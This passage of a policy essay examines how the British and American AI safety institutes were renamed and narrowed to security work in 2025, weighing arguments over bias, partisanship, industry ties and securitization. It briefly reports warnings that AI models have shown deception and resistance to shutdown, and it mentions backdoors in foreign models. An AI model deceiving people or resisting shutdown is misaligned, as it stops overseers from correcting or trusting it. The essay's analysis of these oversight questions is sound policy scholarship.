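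The center would also compare American AI systems with those of "adversaries", track how widely people adopt foreign systems, and assess the state of international competition. It would look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden functions that a system's maker can trigger after installation. The center later evaluated Chinese models under these instructions. Looking for backdoors is ordinary security work, but measuring which country is ahead or whose products are popular is closer to market research, and the results are useful to American companies whether or not anybody is at risk.

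The phrase "malign foreign influence" also partly brought back a subject that both governments had otherwise moved away from. The British founding paper treated manipulation and disinformation as societal harms, whoever caused them. Lutnick's statement covered a Chinese model that fed its users government propaganda, but it gave the center no task concerning an American model that misled its users in the same way.

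The last task was the furthest from the center's original purpose. The center would represent American interests abroad, "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and help to ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. Promoting American positions on standards is normal work for NIST, but opposing other countries' laws could conflict with testing AI models for danger, because foreign regulators could cite the center's findings. If the center found that an American model gave dangerous help with a pathogen, publishing the result could strengthen the case for a law that the center was supposed to resist. The department did not say who would decide which regulation was "unnecessary", or what staff should do if the two duties conflicted.

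Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. MeriTalk, a news service on government technology, took Lutnick to mean that the center would embrace innovation without abandoning safety concerns. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece republished by Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a move from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". Carvao is right that the center gained new aims but overstates the contrast with the old institute. In August 2024, NIST (2024) had said that the institute's tests and guidelines would help "accelerate safe AI innovation", and the new center was still to test AI systems for risks involving weapons and cyberattacks. Lutnick kept much of the technical work but gave it a more commercial purpose.

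NIST's own leaders presented a milder version. In slides for its outside advisory committee a week later, NIST (2025) mentioned the new name, the contact with industry and the center's place inside the agency, but left out censorship, foreign adversaries and the resistance to regulation. The slides' list of leadership changes suggests how unsettled the agency was. Craig Burkhardt, who presented it, was acting director, and six of the seven other people on the list were also serving only in an acting capacity.

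### The Action Plan and the order on ideological bias

On 23 July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had ordered in January. Its Office of Science and Technology Policy led the drafting and received more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee (2026). The plan gave the Commerce Department a leading role in setting international standards, protecting intellectual property, enforcing export controls and making advanced AI reliable. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argued that no existing federal institution had the flexibility, scale and technical depth to support all of this, and proposed a new national laboratory. That judgement included the center, which suggests that the administration was adding duties faster than the means to carry them out.

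The plan's most important instruction on societal harms applied to NIST as a whole. It told the agency to revise its AI Risk Management Framework and to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", as quoted by Brookings, a Washington think tank. Removing fairness from the institute's own documents could not have had the same effect, because NIST had begun addressing fairness before the institute existed.

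The instruction was narrower than some descriptions of it. It did not list bias or fairness among the references to delete, so a company could still use a revised framework to check whether its hiring tool discriminated against women. But "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" has no exact boundary, and a cautious editor might also remove passages on unequal treatment. Deleting references to misinformation is a clearer loss. A hospital that follows the framework when it buys a chatbot would no longer find the term in a guide meant to help it foresee problems. The framework is voluntary, so the hospital could still look into misinformation, but it would have to think of it without NIST's help.

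On the day of the plan's release, Trump also signed an executive order barring federal agencies from contracts with companies whose chatbots display partisan bias (Michigan Public, 2025). The order's examples were diversity, equity and inclusion, critical race theory and "transgenderism", which American conservatives associate with the left. Trump said the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality". NIST had removed "AI fairness" from its consortium's list in March, and Trump was using "fairness" to mean political balance.

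There is a reasonable argument for some rule of this kind. A government may specify what it buys, and a civil servant who uses a chatbot to summarise evidence needs one that does not favour a party. The order also applied only to federal purchases. However, its examples weaken the argument because they covered slant in only one direction, and a neutral rule would have covered both. The order could also affect other customers, because a company may find it easier to change its model for everybody than to keep a separate version for federal agencies.

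Brookings thought that the policy itself looked like censorship from the top, which Lutnick had accused the previous administration of practising. A post by lawyers on LexBlog (2025) called the prohibitions "ill-defined" and advised government contractors to follow the guidelines that the White House budget office was due to issue.

Kyle had defended the British change by saying that scientists should not decide what counts as bias. The American government took the opposite course on political bias, because under the July order someone in the government would have to decide whether a model's answers were slanted before an agency could refuse a contract.

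## The case that a narrow mandate protected the institutes

Some people who wanted governments to keep testing AI for catastrophic risks defended the narrower mandates. They argued that little had changed, since both institutes had always worked on security and the new names only made this clearer. They also argued that a body working only on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control can survive a change of government because no party favours those dangers, while work on bias and misinformation gives opponents a reason to close it. The same reasoning is behind the objection to adding power concentration to the list of catastrophic risks.

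### The same work under a new name

Hogarth, defending a decision that ministers had already taken, stated the continuity view most plainly when he claimed that the British institute had focused on security "from the start". He added that he had built "a team of scientists focused on evaluating serious risks to the public", according to the UK government.

Better evidence comes from *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, which the UK institute's staff published in November 2024, three months before the change. They wrote that they "particularly focus on the gravest of risks", which they regarded as the responsibility of governments. That year they had evaluated 16 models, testing whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological misuse, whether they could act autonomously, and how strong their safeguards were. But staff also listed "impacts on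 society" among the subjects of their tests, and they were funding outside research on systemic risks. Hogarth was right about the emphasis, but the institute did have work on societal harms that a narrower mandate could cut.

The American record fits the continuity view better. The institute published two model evaluations before Trump took office, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1, and neither covered bias. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) describes the first as covering biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards, and the second as covering the same subjects except safeguards.

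Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed Lutnick's June 2025 announcement on these grounds. Its president, Carson, called it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties, industry and the public, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He had made the same point about the British institute's name change in February, saying that "the title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on", as quoted in MacKenzie's *UK AI Safety Institute eliminates safety from its name*.

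Carson had some support from inside the government. Days before the announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) quoted a source who had seen an early draft of the press release and said it gave the body largely the responsibilities it already had. The planned name still included "safety" at that point. But Lutnick's final statement also told the center to track foreign competitors and resist foreign regulation, so Carson was describing the testing work rather than the whole mandate. His praise for the administration's decision to continue the tests may have been tactical, since it makes stopping them more awkward. In the same statement, Carson asked Congress to give the center enough resources and authority.

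### The attacks on a wide remit

Dean Ball developed the strategic argument most fully. He began writing on the subject as a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. He later helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan and then joined OpenAI to work on policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. His account of how Republicans saw AI safety is therefore well informed, but he was also a participant.

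In Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, written just after the 2024 election, Ball accused the Biden administration of treating every government action as a chance to advance all its other priorities, an approach he called "everything is everything". Its AI policy had accordingly mixed catastrophic risks with equity and the environment. Ball believed this had turned many Republicans against AI safety, "to the point that some even want to disband" the American institute. He thought a Republican government could still support research on major risks if advocates made narrow alliances on particular issues, but he called this an opportunity, not a prediction.

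Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made most of the documented attacks. On 31 July 2024, according to IT Brew (2024), the Senate commerce committee considered the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written the institute into law. MeriTalk reported that Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, said the bill "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute" run by White House political officials and big technology companies. He complained that NIST's guidance on generative AI counted misinformation, environmental impacts and the worsening of historical biases as risks. In September he demanded that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, explain its part in drafting Biden's AI order and list its federal grants on misinformation or AI. The full title of the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) describes the target as Vice President Kamala Harris's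 "Censorship Agenda".

After the election, Cruz turned his attention to the institutes' partners. In a letter that the journalist Martin Coulter dated to 21 November, he asked the attorney general to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit, should have registered as a foreign agent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* quotes him as saying that the group "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy" because it counted unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. He also noted its joint research with the British institute. He wrote that if the "radical left" brought European AI policy to America, European censorship would come with it.

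Cruz linked fairness, censorship and the American institute most directly in April 2025, when, as committee chair, he wrote to the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit member of the institute's consortium. He said that NIST had tasked the consortium's members with promoting AI "fairness", and that the real aim was a framework "that could be used for policing speech considered objectionable by left-wing arbiters" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). He demanded all the group's documents about the institute since February 2024. Yet fairness had appeared only among the skills that members could bring, not in the consortium's work plan. This supports the strategists' case because it suggests that a subject can harm an institute politically even when the institute does very little work on it.

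Ball made a similar point in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*. He wrote that many people in Washington believed the institute was helping to make AI "woke" or to censor it, but that as far as he knew it had not published any document he would describe that way. He thought the description fitted NIST, its parent agency, better. On this account, the continuity view and the strategic argument support each other, because if the institute had always worked mainly on security, a narrower mandate corrected a false impression while doing little harm to its research.

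A shorter list would not have met Cruz's other objections, though. He also disliked regulation, the influence of large companies and cooperation with Europe. In his November letter he complained about NIST's draft guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models, which he expected to become "a regulatory framework". Misuse is the sort of risk that the strategists wanted to keep on the list. Lutnick later complained of censorship "under the guise of national security", so a security mandate did not protect an institute from that accusation either.

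The wide remit also did not prevent Republicans from supporting the American institute. The committee approved the 2024 bill despite Cruz's objections, and the bill's sponsors included the Republicans Todd Young, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) reported that by December, groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other companies were pressing Congress to fund the institute and make it permanent. Britain is a clearer counterexample. Its institute still tested for societal impacts after Labour replaced the Conservatives in government in 2024, and in November its staff reported that the new government planned to give it a basis in law. A subject can therefore endanger an institute only in a country where that subject is partisan.

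### Defending the American institute as a security body

In February 2025, reported layoffs at NIST made the institute's survival an immediate concern. According to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025), a former senior Commerce Department official said that being "allergic" to the word "safety" might do little harm at first, but that losing sight of what the most powerful models could do would be dangerous later and made no sense for an administration that wanted national dominance.

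Ball made the longer case in his essay on the institute, which the Foundation for American Innovation (2025), a think tank, republished on 6 March. He wanted the government to keep the institute and increase its funding so that it could test what AI could do "in the hands of determined malicious actors". In the previous month, OpenAI and Anthropic had warned that their models might soon give meaningful help with dangerous weapons. The institute had skilled staff, agreements to test models before release, and no regulatory power. Ball asked whether the government should destroy this work because Biden had "polluted the notion of AI safety with a variety of divisive and unrelated topics".

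Others took a similar position. In March 2025 Brookings called for Congress to make the American institute permanent and dedicate it to "specific, realistic risks" to national security and public safety, and approved of the British institute's new name. The Center for AI Policy had already written that copying the British name would be "fine", provided that the American institute still worked on technical failures as well as misuse, such as faulty AI systems in electricity grids, water management or financial markets. After the American institute was renamed, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed building it up to deal with "extreme AI risks".

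These advocates agreed about weapons and cyberattacks but not about loss of control. Brookings dismissed fears of AI escaping human control as "science fantasy" that distracted policymakers, while the Center for AI Policy warned that AI had already shown deception and resistance to being shut down. No party wants to lose control of AI, but politicians who think that is impossible have no reason to fund research on it. A mandate chosen purely for political safety might have excluded loss of control too, the risk that many people worried about catastrophic AI risks care about most.

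The narrower mandate also came too late to have protected the institute from the threatened mass dismissals. Ball reported in his essay that the threat "did not come to fruition" and that the government's personnel office had amended its memo to say that it was not ordering agencies to dismiss probationary staff. Lutnick announced the new mandate three months later. The security arguments may still have helped the institute through that period.

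### What a government tester does best

The strategists also argued that security was the best use of the institutes' limited capacity. They relied on comparative advantage, the economic principle that an organisation should concentrate on the work where its lead over others is greatest, even if it can do other things well. Donelan had made part of the case in 2023, when she said that only governments could run tests touching on national security. The British staff added that they could not publish all their results because the results often contained sensitive material. By contrast, a university can study whether a hiring tool marks women down and publish what it finds.

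Skilled staff were also scarce. When Elizabeth Kelly left the American institute, she said that "no other group with the technical skill or subject matter expertise" matched it anywhere in the federal government, according to Meyer. The British institute's tests had taken thousands of hours to build. Some were "human uplift" studies, in which staff gave novices or students an AI system and measured whether it helped them complete potentially harmful tasks. These studies require people who understand both the danger and experimental design, and work on bias would leave those people less time for them. The loss is smaller if different people do the two kinds of work, since a specialist in discrimination cannot easily replace a virologist.

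The argument that security risks are easier to measure is weaker. A model either completes a hacking task or fails, but when British staff answered the charge that AI safety was science fiction by proposing to "measure that risk", their examples included AI that persuades and manipulates populations. Brookings also pointed out that NIST has tested facial recognition software since 2017 and ranked it by how accurately it identifies people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. Measuring such differences is routine. People disagree more about which differences are unfair, and this was Kyle's reason for keeping scientists out of the matter.

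Finally, other bodies were already responsible for dealing with discrimination. Ball wrote that most of the harms lawmakers wanted to prevent with AI rules were "already unlawful under existing law". An employer who rejects applicants because of their sex breaks the law whether a manager or a program made the decision. By contrast, few organisations can safely test whether a model would help somebody make a nerve agent. NIST's work on facial recognition shows that government could address bias outside the institute, but this is reassuring only while such work continues. The Action Plan's deletions from NIST's risk framework weakened that alternative in the United States.

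Ball himself hoped that the institute would eventually move on from weapons and help industries develop their own tests, so that a hospital, for instance, could check whether an AI system handled its records reliably.

### The premises of the strategic argument

The argument can be set out in six premises:

1. Opponents attacked the American institute, and AI safety policy in general, over bias and misinformation.
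2. Those subjects were a main cause of the hostility, and opponents were not just using them against regulation, Biden or large technology companies.
3. Politicians in every major party want the government to understand the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
4. Once an institute drops bias and misinformation, opponents become less likely to close it, cut its funding or interfere with it.
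5. Other bodies can do most of the work on bias, while few can do the security testing.
6. Losing the institutes' work on bias is a smaller loss than losing the institutes.

The first five claims are factual, and the sixth is a value judgement. Cruz's letters are good evidence that the attacks happened, but his other complaints make it uncertain why they happened. The parties clearly agree on weapons and cyberattacks, but their agreement on loss of control is doubtful. The argument depends most on the claim that opponents would relent, which can only be tested against later events, such as the House science committee's unanimous vote in June 2026 to write the center into law, reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even then, nobody can observe what would have happened to an American institute that kept its wide remit under Trump.

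Whether it is worth narrowing an institute's mandate depends on the value of the work it drops as well as on the risk of closure. Suppose that an institute's security work is worth 100 units and its work on bias is worth 5. Dropping the work on bias is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of closure by five percentage points. But if the work on bias is worth 50 units and the chance of closure is one in five, keeping both kinds of work has an expected value of 120 units, compared with 100 for doing only security work with no risk of closure. Someone who thinks that biased AI is already doing great harm can therefore accept all the factual premises and still reject the case for a narrow mandate.

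### Keeping the work under another label

Critics can object that the institutes could have avoided dropping anything by continuing their work on bias under a less provocative name. American legislators had already tried changing only the institute's name, in Obernolte's 2024 bill. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Americans for Responsible Innovation among its supporters. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic cosponsor, said that the institute's mission "would not change", according to FedScoop, a news service on government technology, but she was disappointed by the new name, which she thought would cause confusion.

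The strategists can reply, drawing on Ball's diagnosis, that opponents objected to the content, so a new title would not address their complaint. Ball wrote that federal guidance and some state laws "really do push a progressive cultural agenda on AI", and that Republicans who saw AI safety as a progressive cause were "not wholly wrong".

Relabelling can also look like concealment. The Future of Privacy Forum announced in 2024 that it had won federal grants to advance Biden's AI order. After Trump revoked the order, the group changed the announcement's title to refer to privacy technology and removed its references to equity. Cruz called this "Orwellian" and suggested that the group might be "rebranding" equity work. He then asked it to identify every document and web page it had updated since election day.

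However, the Forum was altering a public record, and an institute that openly defined a new programme would be less exposed. The British institute kept "human influence" and "societal resilience" among its risk areas after 2025, so it continued some work on society under other headings. The reply is strongest for subjects that one party opposes by name, such as fairness between groups. It is much weaker for manipulation, which a minister worried about hostile states may want to measure as much as a researcher studying societal harms does.

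## The case that the narrowing did harm

Few critics of the new mandates denied that governments should worry about weapons and cyberattacks. Michael Birtwistle is an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society. When Kyle announced the new name, Birtwistle called dealing with national security risks "an essential duty of any government", according to Mark Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. He objected to what ministers had given up to focus on those risks. Other critics objected to the institutes' closer ties with defence bodies and AI companies, or suspected that governments had narrowed the mandates to suit themselves.

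### Discrimination without a tester

Birtwistle said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut "any attention to bias" from the institute's scope, and he saw no clear plan to deal with such harms elsewhere. He cited the International AI Safety Report, which he said treats discrimination and loss of privacy as well-established harms. Ten days later, Kyle cited the same report to Parliament as his reason for keeping risks that come from the models themselves. The report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (Rachovitsa 2025, *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*). It classes both bias and loss of control as malfunctions, so Kyle kept one type of malfunction in the institute's scope and dropped another that has already hurt people.

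His letter speaks of "the most serious risks", but severity does not explain why the list includes fraud and not discrimination, since both mostly harm people one at a time.

In the United States, the complaint came from inside the institute's consortium. The agreement that members signed before March 2025 had encouraged technical work to find and fix discriminatory behaviour in models, according to *NIST Updates Instructions for AI Research, Removing "AI Safety" Focus*, a repost of Wired's report. Members had therefore promised more on fairness than NIST's 2023 work plan asked of them. The new agreement also dropped the development of tools to label synthetic content and trace where content came from. Another repost, EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, quotes an unnamed researcher at a partner organisation, who said that the administration no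 longer counted fairness, safety, responsibility or work on misinformation among its values for AI, and that this "speaks for itself". Researchers feared that discriminatory systems would now go unchecked. These anonymous remarks, made within days of the change, are evidence of how partners received it, but not that any discrimination followed.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, gives some reason to doubt that other researchers would fill the gap. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers to 6.4% and overtook ethics research. But only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

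Part of that contrast follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro defined safety research as work on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, put discrimination under ethics, and assigned each paper to only one class. The concentration of research on race is more telling. Three ethics conferences published 55% of the 254 papers focused on race but only 2.5% of all the papers, so this research continues mostly in a small part of the field. Most of the safety frameworks that AI companies have published set no threshold for discriminatory harm. Silva names the chipmaker NVIDIA and the developer Cohere as exceptions.

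The best reply builds on Ball's point that existing law already covers most such harms. Police, courts and equality regulators can act on them, while an institute without legal powers can only test and report. The Independent reported that Birtwistle cited scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, but these also seem remote from the British institute's work. The Dutch one was probably the childcare benefits affair, in which tax officials, relying partly on a risk-scoring program, wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The institute tests frontier models and would have had little reason to examine a program like that under its old mandate or its new one.

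This reply is strong on enforcement but weaker on evidence. A rejected job applicant cannot see how a model treated thousands of other people. A tester can send the model matched applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the answers, and a court could use the result. But universities can run this test on any released model, so a government institute is needed only when the model is unreleased or the universities lack money.

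American critics may also have lost less than the change of wording suggests. The working groups proposed at NIST's first workshop on the planned institute, in November 2023, included one on society and technology. Oduro (2025), who attended, recalls in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* that she asked for all the groups to consider civil society's concerns, because bias affects evaluation, red teaming and synthetic content. NIST did not take up the point, and it turned the society group into one on safety and security. This happened under Biden, when official enthusiasm for a broad agenda was at its height.

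Birtwistle also thought the narrowing "out of step with what the public wants and expects". Kyle had claimed the opposite, and neither man cited a survey. The nearest thing to a count of public opinion comes from the US. *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) analysed the 10,068 public comments that the White House received on its AI Action Plan. It found that close to 94% of civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of submissions from large technology companies favoured faster development above all. But people who write to the White House about AI are not a representative sample of the public, and the civil society category could include people who worried only about bioweapons.

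### Ties with defence

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticised the British change on security grounds. She pointed to the institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and to recent announcements that large AI companies were using their models for national security. Khlaaf argued that such models have cyber vulnerabilities and that adversaries may be able to extract sensitive training data from them. She welcomed signs that the institute might investigate this, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would give the systems "a clean chit before they are ready" (an official all-clear). She wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships, and ministers had just published one with Anthropic.

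Two months later, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) gave a theoretical basis for this worry in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They start from the ideas of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the field of technological risk analysis. Starr distinguished measuring a risk, which scientists can do, from deciding how much of it to accept, which depends on public values. In a democracy, the expert's role therefore ends with the measurement. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life.

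Nobody has agreed on such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have used their own judgement instead, and justify it by citing an arms race with China. By this reasoning, even excellent tests are not enough if an institute runs them in private for ministers and the military. The institute may establish that a model gives a novice some help with a pathogen, but a few officials then decide, out of public view, whether that is too much. Khlaaf and Myers West were writing about military uses of AI in general, and they dismiss much talk of existential risk as speculative, so their argument gives little support to people who want the 2023 mandate restored unchanged.

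Defenders of the narrowing can cite the UK government's founding argument that only governments can run national security tests. Kyle's letter describes the work with the defence laboratory as assessing the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI, which falls short of approving a system for the battlefield. The institute was never meant to certify models as safe, but a minister could still tell Parliament that it had tested a system and let listeners conclude that the system was safe. Independent checks may also be getting scarcer. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, even outside evaluators have begun to move closer to national security circles to develop their methods alongside the institutes.

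### AI as a security threat

Scholars of international relations call the wider change securitization, the process by which a political actor persuades an audience that something threatens its survival, and so wins acceptance for urgent measures outside ordinary politics. The process depends on the audience accepting the claim, whether or not the danger is real. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) warn that governments can use such claims to justify authoritarian measures. Two days after Lutnick's announcement, Oxford's Nuffield College held a seminar by Renan Araujo of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, titled *The Securitisation of AI Safety Institutes* (2025).

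Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American texts by government bodies, scientific groups and the press. They distinguish threat language, which names an enemy and justifies exceptional steps such as secrecy, from risk language, which treats dangers as diffuse and manages them through precaution. In Biden's 2023 order, about 20% of the coded passages concerned regulation and under 2% concerned militarization. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, about 3% concerned regulation and 11% militarization. The two scholars favour risk language because they think it leads to longer-lasting and more cooperative policy.

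Their texts predate the renamed institutes, but the distinction fits them fairly well. Kyle spoke of people who would use AI "against us", and Lutnick spoke of adversaries, but neither took extraordinary powers. Testing remained voluntary on both sides of the Atlantic. The nearest thing to an exceptional measure was Kyle's decision to share findings on some models with allies but not with the public, so this is a mild case by the strict definition. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of American, European and Chinese policy, also points out that the theory explains how AI reached the security agenda better than it explains what institutions then do about it.

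Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells themselves give the best reply, which is that a state that fears AI-assisted bioweapons may force developers to add safeguards that also protect other countries. States gave up their biological weapons programmes out of self-interest before they negotiated a treaty banning such weapons. The benefit disappears when a government cares more about beating a rival than about the danger, because competition gives it a reason to rush.

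The two institutes' conduct abroad partly supports this. Britain, whose list consists mostly of shared dangers, co-led the last two joint tests of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes that Rachovitsa describes in her November 2025 article. The United States, which had told its center to defend American dominance, stayed out of both. The two governments' proposal to rename the network failed. The director of South Korea's institute commented that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

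### What suits the companies

A security mandate may also suit the companies that supply the models. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed that the White House reimagine the American institute as a "single, efficient 'front door'" to the federal government. In June, Lutnick made the center the "primary point of contact" for industry. Carvão and colleagues connect OpenAI's proposal with its wish to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Oduro contrasts the new role with the old institute's promise to work with universities and civil society as well as industry. The sequence suggests that OpenAI's proposal influenced the change but doesn't prove it, since Biden had already made the Commerce Department the main contact for voluntary tests.

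The language of national security can also help companies. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), major AI companies adopted it in their submissions on the Action Plan, and policymakers who equate AI leadership with national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". A question with several reasonable answers, such as how much testing to require, becomes one about national survival. The institutes' short list of risks also closely resembles the companies' own. Silva notes that developers' safety frameworks have converged on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so government tests for those risks cover little that developers have not already chosen to test themselves. The resemblance could equally come from both sides reading the same research.

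Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, warned in The Independent that if the government lost interest in the data that companies use to train models, it would be handing decisions about that data to "the most powerful internet platforms".

However, a security test can do more harm to a developer's business than a bias test. A finding that a model helps with pathogens could delay its release, while a finding of unequal treatment would more likely lead to some bad press and a correction. The Center for Data Innovation, which wants faster adoption of AI, also criticised the British change. Its *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) said ministers should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using AI, and criticised them for "doubling down" on narrow risks. Kyle could have chosen that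 option if he had mainly wanted to please industry. The American center is harder to defend on this point because Lutnick gave it promotional duties as well as testing.

Paulo Carvão, a former IBM executive, came to see the American renaming as a choice of speed over public accountability, but he was more positive about it at first. In *From safety to secure innovation*, written the day after Lutnick's statement, he welcomed closer work with industry on standards and asked Congress to fund the center permanently and define its mission in law. He found Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory", since the center would hold AI to national security standards that would no longer limit innovators. He also thought that security covers the technical side of AI, while safety can extend to its effects on people and institutions.

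Within a month, Carvão and his co-authors warned of "accelerating past accountability". They proposed a center that would treat national security, public safety and innovation as equal partners, so even they did not think the aims incompatible. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation had given the obvious reply in June, praising the administration for understanding that "innovation and security must go hand in hand", as MacKenzie reported. The two do go together when a flaw would put customers off. But Carson's remark leaves out public safety, and companies have little commercial reason to look for harms that customers never notice.

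### Blaming outsiders

Oduro's account of the new priorities would explain why the British list kept fraud but dropped discrimination. She argues that states now direct research towards harms that threaten the state itself, and that these harms have an identifiable enemy. Some harms to ordinary people, such as child sexual abuse images, also qualify, but bias does not. The argument can go further than hers. Terrorists, hostile governments and fraudsters are outsiders, so an institute that studies them will rarely embarrass its own minister. Bias may be the fault of a ministry, as in the Dutch affair, or of a company that sells to one. A government choosing its own list of risks has a motive to leave such cases out, and the same motive would apply to power concentration.

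Rachovitsa's comparison of the British institute's public materials fits this suspicion. She found that the institute had removed references to "unequal outcomes" and "harming individual welfare", and had replaced "public accountability" with wording about keeping the public safe and secure. In the United States, Lutnick told the center to look for malign influence in adversaries' systems but did not mention American ones. The misinformation work NIST kept is meant for intelligence analysis, where a model's errors would hurt the government itself.

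Rachovitsa also objects to Lutnick's preference for "demonstrable" risks. She argues that a harm remains speculative until somebody researches it, so an official can cite the lack of evidence as a reason not to research it. This is a good objection to the word, but it is weaker for bias, which researchers have demonstrated many times. Her claim that both bodies now focus only on security risks goes too far, because the British research agenda still includes human influence and societal resilience.

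The main difficulty for the selection argument is that Kyle kept loss of control on the list. If an AI system escapes its operators, the fault lies with its developer or whoever deployed it, and either could be a supplier to the British government. Kyle's Munich remark about the weak safeguards of every tested model was also unflattering to Anthropic and its competitors. The American government targeted its own suppliers too, over ideological bias. A simpler explanation is that ministers dropped the subjects that had become partisan, whoever was at fault.

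The two explanations would differ over a fault that is the state's own but not partisan, such as an unreliable AI system in a public service. Kyle's letter mentions AI in critical infrastructure, but only alongside the risk of models acting without human checks, so it does not show which explanation is right. The 2023 mandate did not require the institute to examine the government's own systems. The closest it came was the call for grant applications that Meyer had noticed, which covered AI in transport and emergency services.

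## Which work stopped and which continued

Kyle said in February 2025 that the British institute's work would not change, while his critics said he had cut its attention to bias. The institute's publications and grants from before and after that date show that most of its early work on harms to society continued, and some grew. Bias is the exception, although the institute seems to have done little work on it to begin with.

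The AI Security Institute shares many of its findings on a blog, which published about 25 posts between February 2024 and the change of name, and about 70 more by late October 2026. No title or summary from either period mentions bias, discrimination or fairness. Staff had looked at the subject at least once, since the Guardian reported in February 2024 that the institute's first tests had found AI could produce biased outcomes. A main line of research on bias would have shown up somewhere in nearly a hundred posts, though the blog doesn't cover all the institute's work and studies of other subjects may include checks for bias.

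The other societal harms on the government's 2023 list fared much better.

| Harm listed in 2023 | What the institute published or funded after February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | No evaluation on its blog |
| Loss of privacy | Grants for projects on AI that works out where a photograph was taken, and on AI in wearable devices |
| Manipulation | Two large studies of persuasion, a paper on chatbots that flatter their users, and a test of whether they admit to being AI |
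| Psychological effects | A survey on emotional reliance and a study of what users write when a companion chatbot fails |
| Damage to democracy | A study of voters who use chatbots, and a grant for a project on disinformation during security incidents |

British ministers let staff continue work on manipulation and disinformation, though these cause political quarrels too. They also kept work on harms that they could not easily blame on outsiders, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, which is largely the developer's responsibility. This makes it less likely that ministers chose their list to avoid embarrassment, and more likely that they simply dropped the one subject that had become partisan.

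### Grants before and after the change

The institute's first grant programme began under the old mandate and finished under the new one. In May 2024, Donelan offered up to £8.5 million for research on "systemic AI safety", how society can adapt to AI and withstand its risks, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. When applications opened that October, the government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* gave deepfakes, misinformation and cyberattacks as examples of these risks.

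The AI Security Institute announced 20 grant winners on 3 April 2025, seven weeks after changing its name. According to its *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 300 groups applied. Outside reviewers reduced the applications to 82, a panel of experts assessed those, and the institute picked the winners. The Alan Turing Institute won a grant to study how AI-made disinformation could lead to public disorder after a security incident. A team at Ulster University would examine the use of AI agents in judges' decisions, and another at Queen Mary University of London would study how workplaces can counter AI risks.

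None of the 20 titles mentions bias or discrimination, though the projects on judges and public services may well encounter both. The call for applications had invited such work, so either few researchers proposed it or the selectors preferred other proposals, but the list of winners doesn't show which. The grants were worth up to £200,000 each, so they totalled at most £4 million, less than half of what Donelan had offered.

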